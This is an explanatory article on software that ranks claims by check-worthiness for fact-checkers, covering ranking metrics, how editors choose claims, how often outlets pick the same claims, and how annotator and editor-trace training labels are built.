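# Ranking claims for fact-checkers by computer, and how the rankings compare with editors' choices

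## What claim ranking does and how a ranked list is measured

Claim ranking helps fact-checkers decide what to look at first. Software scores every sentence in a large body of text, such as a day's newspapers or the transcript of a debate, by how much it deserves a check, then sorts the sentences by score. A person reads down from the top and picks which ones to check. These fact-checkers are journalists and researchers who examine what politicians, newspapers and social media users have already said in public and publish what they find. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide as of June 1, 2026, for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University.

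### From a sentence to a published check

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a case that illustrates most of the stages. Full Fact is a British charity with its own fact-checkers and software. The software monitors newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and Hansard, the record of the British parliament. It tags each article with a topic, marks each claim with its type and speaker, scores the claim for check-worthiness and shows the top claims under topic headings each morning. This brought a claim that misreported a study of prostate cancer screening to a fact-checker's attention. The fact-checker judged it worth pursuing and contacted the study's author. The author corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which also corrected its coverage.

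Most claims take more work than that. The fact-checker traces any statistic to its origin, gives the speaker a chance to reply where appropriate, writes an article and hands it to colleagues for review. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, its fact-checkers aim for at least two sources for the central claim, unless only one relevant source exists. Some outlets add a formal verdict. At PolitiFact, an American outlet whose ratings run from True to Pants on Fire, the writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides it.

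Fact-checkers often have to keep correcting a claim after they publish a check, because speakers repeat it. Full Fact (2025) has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. The research behind the first check makes each later correction much quicker.

Ranking comes at the start of this process, when somebody has to find and choose a claim, and plays no part in the verdict. Full Fact's AI team wrote in February 2025 that they never ask a model whether a claim is true.

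### Why somebody has to choose

Research is slow, and a typical article takes about one day to research and write, according to Hassan, Arslan and colleagues' *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017). Nobody seems to have published a newer measurement. An older guide to PolitiFact's Georgia edition, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?*, says the research alone can take hours, a few days, or longer. Output is a more current indicator. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) lists just over 643 fact checks for the year, or two to three per working day for the whole organisation.

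The teams are also small. Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 35.5% had five or fewer. During 2025, 38.3% cut staff. PolitiFact, one of the best-known fact-checkers, has only about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, according to iMEdD Lab.

Full Fact's tools processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday in early 2025, across all the organisations that used them. For Full Fact alone, its 2021 slides *Bad information ruins lives* give a daily intake of 100,000 sentences from British media. At two or three published checks a day, that is roughly one check for every 40,000 sentences. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and many checks concern social media posts from outside that intake, but no plausible correction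 would let a team of ordinary size read everything. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from 21 studies of social media that professional fact-checkers are often slow and cannot easily scale up, though readers generally trust them more than volunteer annotators.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that published fact-checks are not a random sample of what people say, and that fact-checkers do not publish every investigation. A claim may be missing from the archive because it was trivial or because nobody was free to check it that day. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* that many check-worthy claims go unchecked for the second reason.

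### One score, three questions

A check-worthiness score is the number, usually between 0 and 1, by which the software sorts. For ClaimBuster, the system they built, Hassan and colleagues defined it as a probability:

score(x) = P(class = check-worthy | x)

The score is the estimated chance that sentence x is a check-worthy factual sentence. Only the order of the scores affects the ranking, so halving every score leaves the list unchanged. The values themselves matter when someone sets a cut-off, such as 0.5, or interprets a score of 0.7 as an actual 70% chance.

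The number depends on three separate questions that people often confuse: whether the sentence is a claim at all, whether evidence could show it to be true or false, and whether it deserves a fact-checker's time. In the table below, the second sentence is invented and the other three are examples Hassan and colleagues gave for their own classes.

| Sentence | A claim? | Verifiable? | Worth checking? |
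|---|---|---|---|
| "But I think it's time to talk about the future." | No | – | – |
| "I lay awake all night worrying about this vote." | Yes | No | – |
| "Next Tuesday is Election day." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first question is hard to answer for opinions. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, classify "team X is the best team in FIFA 2023" as an opinion rather than a claim, although it is phrased as a statement of fact.

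In the notes to its published data, Full Fact offers a rule of thumb that quantities are often easier to check, while predictions and personal beliefs usually cannot be checked. In 2021 slides, it estimated that most sentences are not claims and that only 30% of claims are checkable. Even a claim that is verifiable in principle may be impossible to check in practice. Nakov and colleagues note that in many countries the government does not publish reliable statistics, so a claim about those statistics cannot be verified. Software that looks for verifiable claims usually ignores this problem, because nobody knows whether the evidence exists until someone looks for it.

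The third question has no fixed answer because, as Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga point out, a claim's worth depends on who wants to know and can rise or fall as a story develops. Editors weigh reach, potential harm and many other factors.

Whether a claim is false is also a separate question from whether it is worth checking. Fact-checkers often do not know at the outset whether a claim is false, and a false claim may not be worth their time. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) gives the example of a news report that names the wrong type of plane in an air crash but correctly tells readers that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died. True claims can also be worth checking, and PolitiFact and CNN both include "True" among their verdicts.

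### From ClaimBuster to language models

Hassan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Texas at Arlington, began work on ClaimBuster in December 2014 and ran it live during the 2016 US presidential debates. They trained it on debate sentences that recruited participants had labelled by hand. By 2017 a second group had instead built a dataset from the debate sentences that fact-checkers had actually checked, and the ClaimRank system of 2018 used that dataset. The first of the CheckThat! shared tasks, contests in which research teams run their systems on common data, was also held in 2018. By 2020, as Nakov and colleagues recount, entrants were using BERT and RoBERTa, language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Large language models (LLMs), which can score claims from written instructions, came next. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga describe a 2022 experiment in which GPT-3,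 fine-tuned only on English examples, was competitive with BERT models trained separately on each language. In early 2025 Full Fact was testing generative models to find health claims in long videos. Its software can now also put claims that are likely to be harmful first, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network.

### Measuring a ranked list

Suppose a system scores ten sentences from a speech, and a careful reader considers three of the ten check-worthy.

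| Place | Sentence | Score | Check-worthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violent crime has doubled since 2019. | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | Two hundred people came to our meeting last night. | 0.84 | No |
| 3 | One in five nurses quit last year. | 0.77 | Yes |
| 4 | The last election fell on a Thursday. | 0.62 | No |
| 5 | My father drove a bus for thirty years. | 0.55 | No |
| 6 | The minister voted against free school meals. | 0.48 | Yes |
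| 7 | Every home will run on clean power by 2040. | 0.33 | No |
| 8 | This budget is a disgrace. | 0.21 | No |
| 9 | Why won't she answer the question? | 0.12 | No |
| 10 | Thank you all for coming. | 0.03 | No |

**Precision at k** is the share of the top k items that are correct. Two of the top three sentences are check-worthy, so precision at 3 is 2/3, or 0.67. **Recall at k** is the share of all the correct items that appear in the top k. The top three contain two of the three check-worthy sentences, so recall at 3 is also 0.67. The two scores are equal here only because k is the same as the number of check-worthy sentences. At k = 5, precision drops to 2/5, or 0.40, while recall stays at 0.67, because neither of the two extra sentences the reader goes through is check-worthy.

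**Average precision** avoids the choice of a cut-off. It takes the precision at each place where a correct item appears, and averages those values over all the correct items. Here the places are 1, 3 and 6:

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

Average precision is sensitive to order near the top of the list. If the first two sentences swapped places, precision at 3 would still be 0.67, but average precision would fall to 0.56.

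**F1** combines precision and recall for one fixed selection:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a cut-off score of 0.5, the system selects the top five sentences, and F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 / (0.40 + 0.67), which is 0.50. F1 is 0.67 for the top three and also for the top six, where precision is 0.50 and recall is 1. A three-sentence list that misses one good claim therefore has the same F1 as a six-sentence list that misses none. An editor with ten minutes to spare would prefer the shorter list, but an editor on election night might well want the longer one.

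The **base rate** is the share of all items that are check-worthy, here three in ten. A random order would give a precision of 0.30 on average, so a useful ranking must do better than that. Real streams of text have far lower base rates, which makes high precision hard to reach, because even a small error rate on the many other sentences produces more false alarms than there are check-worthy sentences. If 10 sentences in 1,000 are check-worthy, and a system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it raises about 50 false alarms and its precision is only about 15%.

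ClaimBuster's 2017 results show how much the score depends on the share of check-worthy sentences in the material. In the debate transcripts, 23.5% of the labelled sentences were check-worthy, as were about 94 of the system's top 100. Hassan and colleagues also tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen political tweets, of which only 39 were check-worthy, and 19 of its top 100 were among them. Part of the drop came from the change of material, because the system had learned from debates, but even a perfect ranking could have scored no higher than 39 out of 100. The system's top 100 contained nearly half of the check-worthy tweets, about five times as many as a random hundred would, but about four in five tweets on that list would still have been useless to a fact-checker.

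### When the judges disagree

Each of these measures needs an answer key, and the key comes from people, who do not always agree. The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa. It starts from the share of items on which they agree and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

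Suppose one judge marks sentences 1, 3 and 6 in the invented speech as check-worthy, and a second marks 1, 2 and 3. They differ on sentences 2 and 6 and agree on the other eight, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each judge marks 30% of the sentences as check-worthy. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, well below the observed agreement.

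Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when few sentences are check-worthy. If the first judge marks three sentences in ten as check-worthy, a second judge who marks none will agree with the first on 70% of sentences, but kappa will be 0. If the first judge marks only one in a hundred, agreement will rise to 99% and kappa will still be 0.

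## How fact-checkers and editors choose claims

Fact-checkers decide which claims to check every working day, and they consider much more than a claim's wording. They usually know who made the claim, roughly how many people heard it and whether anyone is free to check it. Many organisations publish rules for choosing claims, but the rules leave much to judgement, and outlets that watch the same debate choose quite different claims.

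### Where the claims come from

At Full Fact, one person follows senior politicians from studio to studio each morning, and colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media. Software helps, especially with claims the team has already checked, but in April 2025 Full Fact still called the search for claims labour-intensive. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* describes a similar routine of reading transcripts, speeches, news stories, press releases and campaign brochures. PolitiFact's journalists also often check statements that readers send in.

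Readers' tips matter most on private messaging apps, which outsiders cannot search. *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), a Facebook-funded report by the charity Full Fact, draws on interviews with 19 fact-checking teams around the world. Maldita.es in Spain received 1,500 to 2,000 WhatsApp messages a day in the first month of the 2020 lockdown. La Silla Vacía in Colombia had closed its WhatsApp line because it could not keep up, and people who got no answer had become annoyed. Several teams scrolled through tips on a phone, copied them into a shared document and sorted them by hand, though software has since taken over some of that work.

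Social media companies are a third source of claims. In 2020 Facebook gave its partner organisations a queue of posts that users had reported or its software had flagged as possibly false. Partners told Full Fact that they found posts in the queue they would otherwise have missed, but also that it was full of advertisements, music videos and opinion. One partner estimated that about 30% of the posts could be checked, up from none a year earlier. Africa Check's South African office might see a thousand items in English and only 50 in isiZulu. The queue also included popular, accurate news stories, apparently because the software treated rapid sharing as a warning sign.

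These sources limit which claims editors can choose from, before they apply any rules. A team that works mainly from a platform's queue chooses among viral posts, while one that reads transcripts chooses among politicians' statements.

### Who decides, and by which tests

Choosing which claims to check often involves several people. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries about how they set priorities. A Polish interviewee described a "media scan" in which the whole team suggests topics. The writer then usually picks one, sometimes on an editor's advice. A Ukrainian editor's team decides in group chats. Some interviewees recalled arguments over what to cover, and one editor worried that if one person decided alone, the choice would just reflect that person's taste.

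PolitiFact gives its journalists five questions. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, not part of PolitiFact's rules.

| PolitiFact's question | What someone needs to know to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement rooted in a verifiable fact? | Mostly the wording |
| Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? | Something about the subject |
| Is it significant, and not just a slip of the tongue? | The speaker and the stakes |
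| Are others likely to repeat it? | The audience and the news of the day |
| Would a typical person wonder whether it is true? | What people already believe |

In an older version on PolitiFact's own site, the second question is whether the statement leaves a misleading impression. Journalists can apply that test to a statement even if every word of it is accurate.

PolitiFact also tries to choose statements from both Democrats and Republicans "without keeping count", but it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. In 2020 it told Full Fact that the time it spent on President Trump had reduced its ability to check more normal statements.

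Full Fact gives priority to claims with "the most potential to cause harm to people's lives", and it takes its core topics from a regular Ipsos poll on the issues that concern the public. It also considers prominence. If it has to choose, it will usually check the prime minister on national radio before a local councillor on local radio, even if both are wrong. Repetition is another reason to act, followed by many other considerations, including how wrong the claim is, whether a correction is achievable, whether the topic is new and whether readers have asked about it. Full Fact assigns no weights to these factors and admits that "it's not an exact science".

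These rules are loose enough that two careful editors can follow them and reach different answers. *Why we fact check what we fact check* (2024) defends Full Fact's decision to check a rumour that Tesco was selling carrots grown in Chernobyl, on the grounds that some people do believe such things. An editor who asked PolitiFact's fifth question, whether a typical person would wonder if the claim is true, might well have decided not to check it.

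Money also influences which claims fact-checkers choose, though the published rules barely cover it. According to Full Fact, Facebook took no part in its partners' individual choices, but the partners had monthly targets, which made straightforward claims attractive. Some of the fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to write as many checks as possible because a platform paid them per check. Others felt pressure to check whatever was already on the front pages because that brought in readers. Some organisations depended on the platforms' money to keep operating. Reporters' Lab reports that Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok.

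### How fact-checkers apply the tests in practice

All 23 fact-checkers interviewed by Sehat and colleagues said they would prioritise misinformation that could cause physical harm, such as a rumour that provokes an attack or a false cure. Misinformation that could damage society, such as false claims about an election, came next. They also weighed how far a claim had spread, whether it fitted a larger false narrative and whether it attacked a group that already faced prejudice. But few could describe a systematic method for weighing these factors. They relied on individual judgement and on talking each case through.

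The sample leans towards bigger teams. Eighteen of the 23 interviewees worked in organisations with more than 12 employees, whereas most organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey have ten or fewer full-time staff. The research team recruited 12 of the interviewees through personal contacts. Smaller teams with less time seem unlikely to be more systematic, but this can't be confirmed from the interviews.

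Sehat and colleagues' remedy is a questionnaire built around five dimensions, whose initials spell FABLE:

- **Fragmentation**: how far the message could damage trust and cohesion in a society.
- **Actionability**: how readily it could lead to direct harm, such as violence.
- **Believability**: how likely people are to accept it.
- **Likelihood of spread**: how far it is likely to travel.
- **Exploitativeness**: how far it plays on fear or on a vulnerable group.

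Sehat and colleagues chose dimensions that come in degrees, which makes their questionnaire easier to answer. It is fairly easy to say which of two rumours is spreading faster, but much harder to say whether a slow harm to many people matters more than a quick harm to a few. If one claim is spreading fast and another is more likely to get somebody hurt, the team still has to decide which matters more. Four fact-checkers commented on a draft before Sehat and colleagues settled the final version.

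Cunliffe-Jones offers a more sequential test. He compared 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading to find what separated those that led to harm from similar ones that did not. The first step in his model is to judge whether a claim, if believed, creates a substantially false understanding. The second is to judge whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and the third is to judge whether those people have the means and the motive to act. How many people must believe it depends on the harm. One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizzeria that followed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, while a damaging consumer boycott needs thousands.

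Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied one trial and concluded that the model can help focus limited resources on urgent claims. It is not yet known whether different users reach the same answers. An editor who is still choosing claims would also have to guess the answer to the model's first question, because it draws on evidence from the fact-check itself.

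For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles that more than 20 organisations in eight countries published in 2022. She found that fact-checkers normally consider a claim only if evidence could in principle settle it, enough data is available, and it has already spread widely. Their other priorities varied with the type of organisation. Independent fact-checkers and the fact-checking desks of established media put more emphasis on prominent sources than global news agencies did, and checked public figures slightly more often. Independents particularly valued requests from users, while established media and agencies cared more about timeliness. These associations were moderate, so an organisation's type is only a rough guide to which claims it will pick.

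*What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) applies news value theory, which explains what becomes news by features of the event, such as timeliness, negativity, prominence and closeness to the audience. It draws on interviews with ten fact-checkers from six organisations in Germany and Austria, and on 4,959 fact-checks, linked to 9,189 claims, that four organisations published between 2019 and 2023. The usual news factors mattered, as did some specific to fact-checking, such as whether anyone could verify the claim and what its originator seemed to intend. Reach had a special position because fact-checkers can cite likes and shares to justify a choice, whereas they can only discuss how much a claim matters to people's lives. Much of the material they checked from alternative media had also circulated on social media, where they could estimate its reach.

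In both studies, the analysis of articles covers only claims that fact-checkers checked, not those that editors considered and dropped. It can show that many checked claims came from prominent people, but not whether prominence influenced editors' choices. If nearly all the claims that editors considered came from prominent people, most checked claims would too, even if editors ignored prominence.

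### When checking a claim spreads it

Editors sometimes choose not to fact-check a false and potentially harmful claim because hardly anyone has seen it. A fact-check has to repeat the claim to correct it, and it may reach far more people than the original did.

Suppose 300 people have seen a false rumour and 60 of them believe it. A fact-check then draws 20,000 readers, and one in a hundred of them later remembers the rumour but forgets the correction. Even if the article persuades all 60 original believers that the rumour is false, the number of believers rises from 60 to 200. If 60,000 people had believed the rumour at first, the article would have needed to persuade only 200 of them to offset the new believers.

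Fact-checkers in every one of these interview studies worried that checking a claim could spread it. Teams told Full Fact in 2020 that they avoided shocking claims with only 15 likes, and tips sent by only one WhatsApp user. PesaCheck, which works in East Africa, asks its writers to consider whether a check will "just create more buzz and confusion". The German and Austrian interviewees used reach mainly to judge whether the public needed a check. These accounts do not measure how often a check has spread a claim. Full Fact's own review of the research found that "backfire" effects, in which a correction strengthens a false belief, are rare. That is reassuring about people who already believed the claim, but it is little evidence about people who first meet it in the fact-check.

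Waiting for a post to pass a threshold also has a drawback, since many people have seen it by then. Some teams in 2020 used cut-offs such as 3,000 retweets or 5,000 shares. A South American interviewee told Sehat and colleagues that a useful tool would show whether a claim was starting to spread, at its peak or already fading, because the total alone does not distinguish these stages.

The totals can also mislead. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, warned Full Fact that organised groups of accounts inflate them. Totals can also be too low. Fake videos in the Philippines announcing a celebrity's death asked viewers to share them before they could keep watching. Each share could create a new web address, so one hoax might have hundreds of addresses, and a tool that counted each separately would underestimate its spread. Outsiders cannot compile totals for encrypted apps.

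Software that is given only the text of a claim cannot apply a reach threshold. It may rank an alarming post that eleven people have read above a duller one that has reached a million, and the person reading the list has to notice the difference in reach.

### How often organisations choose the same claims

Fact-checkers hardly need to worry about amplifying a claim from a presidential debate, because a huge audience has already heard it. Debates also allow the cleanest comparison between outlets, since they all choose from the same transcript. In *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat*, Vasileva, Atanasova and colleagues (2019) used four debates from the 2016 US campaign that nine outlets all checked: PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, ABC, CNN, NPR, *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. The transcripts contain 5,415 sentences.

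| Outlets that checked the sentence | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 4,535 |
| One | 492 |
| Two | 191 |
| Three | 100 |
| Four or five | 66 |
| Six to eight | 30 |
| All nine | 1 |

The outlets checked 880 sentences between them, or 16% of the total. More than half of those, 492, were checked by only one outlet, and the other 388 by two or more.

The same counts give a rough idea of how well one newsroom's choices predict another's. If one outlet checked a sentence, the chance that another outlet picked at random also checked it is about 24%. That is about seven times what chance would produce, since the average outlet checked only 3.4% of all sentences. Any two outlets made the same choice on about 95% of sentences, but almost entirely because both skipped the same ones. Kappa for more than two judges, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.21.

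That agreement is weak, but much stronger than random choice would produce. Four or more outlets chose the same sentence in 97 cases. If each outlet had chosen the same number of sentences at random, there would have been about one such case. Even if only a third of the sentences were serious candidates, random choice among them would have produced about 17.

Counting by sentence also makes the outlets' choices look more different than they were. In the first presidential debate, Hillary Clinton said that Donald Trump thought climate change was a Chinese hoax, and Trump replied, "I did not." Six outlets checked her sentence and five checked his, but only three checked both. PolitiFact and NPR checked only the denial, while CNN, *The Guardian* and FactCheck.org checked only the accusation. Eight of the nine outlets therefore checked at least one of the two sentences.

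Other differences in what outlets checked are harder to explain. Six outlets checked Clinton's statement that independent experts expected Trump's tax plan to eliminate 3.5 million jobs. Only the *Chicago Tribune* checked her next sentence, which said the same experts expected her own plans to create 10 million jobs. Both sentences are verifiable claims about what experts had found.

Organisations' choices overlap much less when they choose from everything in circulation. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared claims checked between January 2016 and August 2022 by PolitiFact and by Snopes, an American site best known for investigating internet rumours. Only 749 of the 11,639 Snopes claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact, and 722 of the 10,710 PolitiFact claims (6.7%) had a match at Snopes.

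Software matched claims by comparing the words in each pair and giving rare words more weight. The appendix *Matching claims* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on pairs that people had matched by hand. In that test, 75% of the matches the software found were right, and it found 69% of the real ones. The false matches and the missed ones largely cancel out, so if the same rates held for the full comparison, the true share of Snopes claims with a match would be about 7%.

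The hand-matched pairs came from a 2018 study by Lim, which compared 1,178 PolitiFact checks of 2016 presidential candidates with 325 by *The Washington Post* and found 77 claims in common. Those claims make up 6.5% of PolitiFact's list but 24% of the *Post*'s, because the *Post*'s list is shorter.

### Why the overlap is low

Snopes and PolitiFact must choose different claims largely because they cover different beats. Snopes looks into rumours about politics, health, science and entertainment, while PolitiFact concentrates on what politicians and public figures say. Snopes also rated 29% of its claims true or mostly true, against 11% at PolitiFact, which suggests that they were looking for different things. *Matching claims for the four fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared four organisations, and its results fit this explanation. PolitiFact had also checked 9.6% of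 the US-related claims that Logically checked. The Australian Associated Press, with an archive about the same size as Logically's, had under 1% in common with either Snopes or PolitiFact, because it mostly covers Australia.

If outlets choose different claims because they cover different beats, editors' choices remain a good standard as long as each system is judged against the choices of the editors it was built for. A ranking built for PolitiFact should put the kind of claim PolitiFact checks at the top, and a poor match with Snopes's list would not be a flaw.

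There is little sign that overlap is low because organisations leave alone what others have covered. In April 2021 Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the same claim false, in an article that cited Snopes's. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, take the 6.5% figure as evidence of poor coordination, which they say can leave gaps in coverage and waste resources. The figure alone does not support that conclusion, because two teams with fixed capacity cover more claims when their lists differ. Heavy overlap would be the more obvious waste. Finding the gaps would require looking at the important claims that neither team checked.

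If outlets divide the work of checking claims, even unintentionally, a claim missing from one outlet's list may be one that another outlet checked first. The combined choices of several outlets would then be a better standard for judging a ranking than the choices of one.

Space partly explains why the nine outlets chose different claims from the debates. Most checked about 50 sentences per debate and PolitiFact checked as many as 99, so a list of 50 could cover only about half of PolitiFact's longest list. Beats and a division of labour don't explain the differences very well, because all nine outlets were covering the same event for a broadly similar purpose. The remaining differences probably come from editors disagreeing about what matters, and from some luck when they have to pick the last few claims from a dozen candidates. To separate judgement from luck, researchers would need a record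 of what each newsroom considered and dropped, or an experiment in which the same editors chose twice.

Two organisations can agree that a claim is false and still disagree about whether it was worth checking. Snopes and PolitiFact agreed almost perfectly on verdicts. Of the 749 matched Snopes claims, 521 had the same rating at PolitiFact, and Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction among the rest after allowing for differences in rating scales, emphasis and timing.

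If outlets differ over what matters, no single list is the right answer. In the 2016 debates, a system that agreed with one outlet as often as another newsroom did would have had a precision of about 24%, which looks poor without that comparison. A system could score higher by learning one outlet's habits, which would make it useful to that outlet but no better at identifying important claims. Editors' choices are most reliable as a standard for the 57 sentences that at least five of the nine outlets chose. Missing those is a serious fault in a ranking, but missing a sentence that only the *Chicago Tribune* checked may not be.

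## What the training labels stand for

Developers usually build a ranking system from a few thousand sentences or posts already labelled, for example, as "check-worthy" or "not check-worthy". Training adjusts the software until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. A high score means only that a new sentence resembles those labelled "check-worthy". LLMs can score sentences without this training, but researchers still use labelled data to measure how well the LLMs do.

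Developers can pay or persuade people to judge each sentence, which produces annotator labels, or look up which sentences fact-checkers went on to check, which produces editor-trace labels. Annotators judge every sentence, but few of them have had to decide how to use a newsroom's time. Editor-trace labels reflect real choices by professionals but don't show why the other sentences went unchecked.

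### ClaimBuster's annotators

Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, describe how the ClaimBuster team labelled its data. The team took the transcripts of all 33 US general election presidential debates from 1960 to 2016, kept only what the candidates said and dropped sentences of fewer than five words. That left 23,533 sentences, which people sorted into three classes:

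- Check-worthy factual sentences contain a claim whose truth the general public would want to know, such as "My opponent opposed the missile defenses."
- Unimportant factual sentences contain a claim that the public would not care to check, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years."
- Non-factual sentences contain no factual claim. Opinions, promises and many questions belong here, such as "We need to cut the business tax rate in America."

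Of the 405 participants, 370 were students and six were journalists. Each began with 40 practice sentences, and after every answer the website showed the correct label and an explanation from three experts. About one in ten of the sentences that followed was a hidden test, drawn from 1,032 sentences that the experts had labelled unanimously. A right answer scored −0.2, confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one scored 2.5, and any other mistake scored 0.7. The team treated participants as "top-quality" if they had labelled at least 50 sentences and their average score was zero or lower. A participant could therefore qualify with about 7% of the test sentences wrong if every mistake was of the worst kind, or 22% if all were milder. In total, 101 people qualified, including 86 students and four journalists.

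The website stopped showing a sentence once top-quality participants had given it at least two labels of the same class and that class made up more than half of their labels for it. The first two labels were enough if they matched, and otherwise a third could decide the class. Only 220 sentences never met this rule, and the team gave each its most common label. In the full set, including the experts' own sentences, 24.0% are check-worthy, 10.5% are unimportant and 65.5% are non-factual.

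Participants found importance harder to judge than factual content. Two labels were enough for 64% of the non-factual sentences but only 35% of the unimportant ones. On the hidden tests, the most common mistake among top-quality participants was to mark an unimportant claim as check-worthy.

ClaimBuster defines check-worthiness by what the general public wants to know, but its quality control rewarded people for agreeing with three experts. In *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, Allein and Moens (2020) argue that the labels may therefore reflect those experts' interests. They also note that in the first round of labelling, participants marked claims by recent candidates as check-worthy more often than claims by earlier ones, unsurprisingly, since few people still wonder about the disputes of 1960. One sentence from that year's debates, about the islands of Quemoy and Matsu,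 received 14 labels from top-quality participants.

### Labelling the type of claim instead

Full Fact tried to avoid the problem by leaving importance out of its labels. In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues considered importance too subjective and changeable to label, and thought fact-checkers should judge it themselves. Claims about the European Union, for instance, became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum. An early version of the instructions mentioned trivial claims, but the team dropped that category because deciding what was trivial could be political. One annotator might consider "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial, while another might read it as a claim about the law.

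The final version asked annotators to choose one of seven types:

| Type | Example | Counted as a claim in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 wait longer than 6 weeks to be seen by a doctor." | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility." | Yes |
| Current laws or rules | A claim that one adult may look after fewer children in Britain than elsewhere in Europe | Yes |
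| Prediction | "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." | Yes |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit." | No |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote." | No |
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | No |

Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television. They also saw the two sentences before each one, and the software stopped showing a sentence once five people had labelled it. After the team merged the seven types into two classes, 4,777 sentences had a clear majority label, and 804 of those (17%) were claims.

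Full Fact's editorial habits still influenced the labels. The "other" type includes voting records, quotations and statements about opinion polls, which evidence can often settle. But Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted this type as negative, partly because volunteers often confused it with "not a claim" and partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about such claims. They also added 794 claims from Full Fact's database, which made up nearly half of the positive examples in the final training data. A system trained on these labels mostly learns to recognise the types of claim Full Fact handles, and an editor still has to decide which of them matter.

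Annotators can also judge importance through several separate questions. For tweets about COVID-19, Firoj Alam and other organisers of the CheckThat! contest had annotators answer such questions before choosing a final label. The questions included whether the tweet contained a verifiable factual claim, whether it was harmful and whether it was of general interest (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims*). Separate answers help show why a tweet got its label, and a newsroom that cares mainly about harm could train a model on that answer alone. But somebody still has to combine the answers into one label, and a tweet about a false cure that few people would care about could be labelled check-worthy or not.

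The English set had 1,312 tweets. Three annotators judged each new test tweet. The majority vote set the label, and another person reviewed disagreements. For the Arabic training data, the organisers kept only tweets on which all annotators had agreed. That makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases that are hardest for an editor.

### Labels from published fact-checks

Researchers who use editor-trace labels split a debate transcript into sentences, collect the articles that fact-checkers published about the debate and mark the sentences whose claims those articles examine. Fact-checkers check claims rather than sentences, so the two don't line up neatly. Elsayed, Nakov and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab*, used these rules for that year's contest:

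1. If FactCheck.org challenged part of a sentence, the whole sentence is positive.
2. If the claim runs over several sentences, all of them are positive.
3. If the speaker repeats the claim, every repetition is positive, even if the article quotes only one.
4. A person then reviews the labels and moves, adds or removes some by hand.

The third rule fixes a fault that Konstantinovskiy and colleagues criticised in earlier data, where a repeated claim could be labelled positive in one place and negative in another. The second rule creates some odd examples, such as two sentences that Allein and Moens quote from a 2018 press conference, where Donald Trump said of an allegation, "They didn't know the time. They didn't know the year." Both are labelled positive, but neither means much without context, which is missing when software processes one sentence at a time.

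The share of sentences that count as check-worthy depends heavily on the source of the labels.

| Data | What a positive label means | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster, US debates 1960–2016 | Annotators thought the public would want to know whether it was true | 24% |
| Full Fact, British political television | Annotators chose one of four types of claim | 17% |
| Four US debates in 2016 | At least one of nine outlets checked it | 16% |
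| CheckThat! 2019, test data | FactCheck.org challenged it | 1.6% |
| CheckThat! 2021 debates, training data | PolitiFact checked it | 1.0% |

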